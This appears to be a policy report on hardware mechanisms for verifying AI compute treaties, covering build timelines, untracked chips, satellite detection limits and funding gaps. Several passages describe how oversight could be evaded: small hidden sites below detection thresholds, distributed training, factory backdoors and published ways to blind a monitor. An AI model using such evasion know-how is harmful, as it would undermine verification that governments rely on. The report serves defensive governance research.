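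The design time is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its schedules. Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put a major design change at three years, which would make the total 5.7–6.9 years. Other estimates cover different kinds of mechanism:

| Estimate | What it covers | Time needed | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEGs built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | August 2030 to late 2034 |
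| Aarne, Fist and Withers | On-chip mechanisms in wide use | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEGs through firmware or added parts | 2–4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one flexHEG that fits existing chips | Under 2 years | Before late 2028 |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Export checks, including pings | About 1 year | Late 2027 |

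Scher and Thiergart made their estimate in November 2024, and no public test of a complete flexHEG was easy to find two years later. This is only weak evidence that they were too optimistic, because no team is known to have had enough money to build the whole device.

Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such a mechanism, until about 2032 under pessimistic assumptions or 2036 under optimistic ones. Built-in mechanisms could easily miss the earlier date even if work on them began now. Both dates come from scenarios, so they are better evidence that the work is urgent than that it has a fixed deadline.

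The displacement time comes from Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If every new chip carried the mechanism, the old chips' share of the total after *t* months would be

2^(−*t*/10)

The old chips would provide 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If the total doubled only every 20 months, they would still provide 20% after 3.9 years.

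The calculation also assumes that frontier models will keep needing more computing power, but a treaty could stop that growth. If states capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP, today's chips would remain powerful enough to exceed the cap for as long as they worked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

### Chips outside the scheme

A mechanism on a chip provides no information about chips that lack it or that their owners never declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Hardware-enabled mechanisms mainly address chips already under monitoring, and the paper found the same emphasis across the eight proposals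 for international agreements it reviewed.

Epoch AI's figures show how much remains unknown about where frontier AI chips are and who owns them. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 3 million, or 15%. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

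Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% figure overstates the problem. The 78% figure understates it, since knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were as fast as H100s and ran together at 40% of full speed, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month.

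Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. At 40% of full speed, a group of H100s that takes nine or ten months to reach a training limit would look like this:

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 10,000 | 10 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
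| 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | About 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much worse for smaller sites. They cite a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also harder to find from electricity records. An estimated 335–1,325 data centres are above 10 MW, but 10,000–30,000 are above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

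Four missed sites are far too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers. But these results also apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

The training limit will probably have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. Two of the eight proposals would already ban training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP, limits low enough that someone could exceed them at a site satellites would probably miss.

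Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the other two tasks remain more feasible. Governments can track new chips because so few companies make them, and could halt production as a last resort. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip, whatever the limit, and shut down the whole site if they remain unsure. This argument is convincing if inspectors monitor every chip all the time. It doesn't hold for cheaper schemes that inspect random samples, such as Shavit's, because detecting smaller runs takes far more inspections.

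Once every new chip is monitored, the number of undeclared chips can't grow, so inspectors would mainly have to search for them when the agreement starts. This is a strong reason to set up a registry early, since any chip sold without one could later be hidden. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can spread one training run across many small sites.

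### What the grants paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round was only for flexHEGs, so its grants can be compared with the four projects that Petrie and Aarne say a flexHEG needs:

| Project | Work needed (person-years) | Grants with visibly related work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | TamperSec, perhaps Earendil |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | Amodo's tests of network cards are relevant |
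| Verified record of each computation | About 24 | WPI and UMass Amherst are working on an alternative |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | At least 14 | None |

The enclosure needs the least work and has the clearest funding, though the estimate doesn't cover an enclosure that disables the chip. The verified record and the automatic checks together need at least 38 person-years of work. At $200,000 per person-year, that comes to at least $7.6 million, nearly twice the whole grant round.

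The comparison is incomplete because about half the money was for Earendil, USC and Oregon State, whose flexHEG results were not easy to find. One of these grantees may be working on the missing software.

Ansari recommends more research into on-chip FLOP counting, proof of training, flexHEGs and hardware-enforced licences. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call invited proposals on the last two. Longview also sought work on analogue sensors, which could partly replace on-chip counting, but gave lower priority to workload attestation, which includes proof of training.

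That was a reasonable choice for a budget of at most $10 million, but it left proof of training without an obvious large funder. A treaty would need proof of training to check how a secret model was made. Factory backdoors, which were Ansari's main worry about states, also had low priority.

Neither funder asked for better ways to find undeclared chips. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, this is the largest gap, but they caution that research may also make the least progress there. Intelligence agencies already spend heavily on satellites and informants, so a small grant would probably do more for a chip registry than for another detection method.

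### What only chip makers can do

A grantee who wrote a working licence check could not install it without Nvidia's signature. Grantees would also need Nvidia's help to make the GPU sign location replies itself, to let an outside device read the GPU's memory during confidential computing, or to put a guarantee processor inside the chip.

Outsiders can do much more around the chip, such as attaching power sensors, building enclosures, recording network traffic and running landmark servers. They could also design a replacement network card, but Petrie and Aarne warn that installing it in large data centres would require substantial cooperation from chip designers or operators. Less critical parts, such as the controller that manages a server remotely, would need less cooperation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outsiders who expect little help start with the parts that disrupt a data centre least,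 even though the result would be less secure and less capable.

Grants can pay for designs, outside equipment and attacks on prototypes. But getting a mechanism into Nvidia's firmware or silicon requires a law, demand from a large customer or Nvidia's own interest in having it.

### A small circle of funders and researchers

The same few people and organisations appear throughout this field. O'Gara, Dalrymple and Ammann have worked for funders and written about the mechanisms, and Tallinn has ties to the Future of Life Institute, the second-largest funder of the 2024 round. Amodo Design received a grant in that round, is now a partner of ARIA, and hosted the H200 that Kimpson used.

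These links are not evidence that anyone steered money improperly. Few people know both AI policy and hardware security, and a funder who wants good advice has to ask some of them. The links also don't guarantee favourable results, since Kimpson used a grantee's machine and published several ways to blind the monitor.

Agreement between documents is weaker evidence than it looks. Ansari, for example, has no obvious connection to the funders but relies heavily on papers by Petrie, Aarne, Kulp and their co-authors to judge location checks, licences, off-switches and flexHEGs. Those researchers proposed or helped to develop many of the designs, so their estimates of cost and time deserve the same caution as any engineer's estimates for their own project. Lucid's testbed is valuable because the people trying to break the system work for a different organisation.
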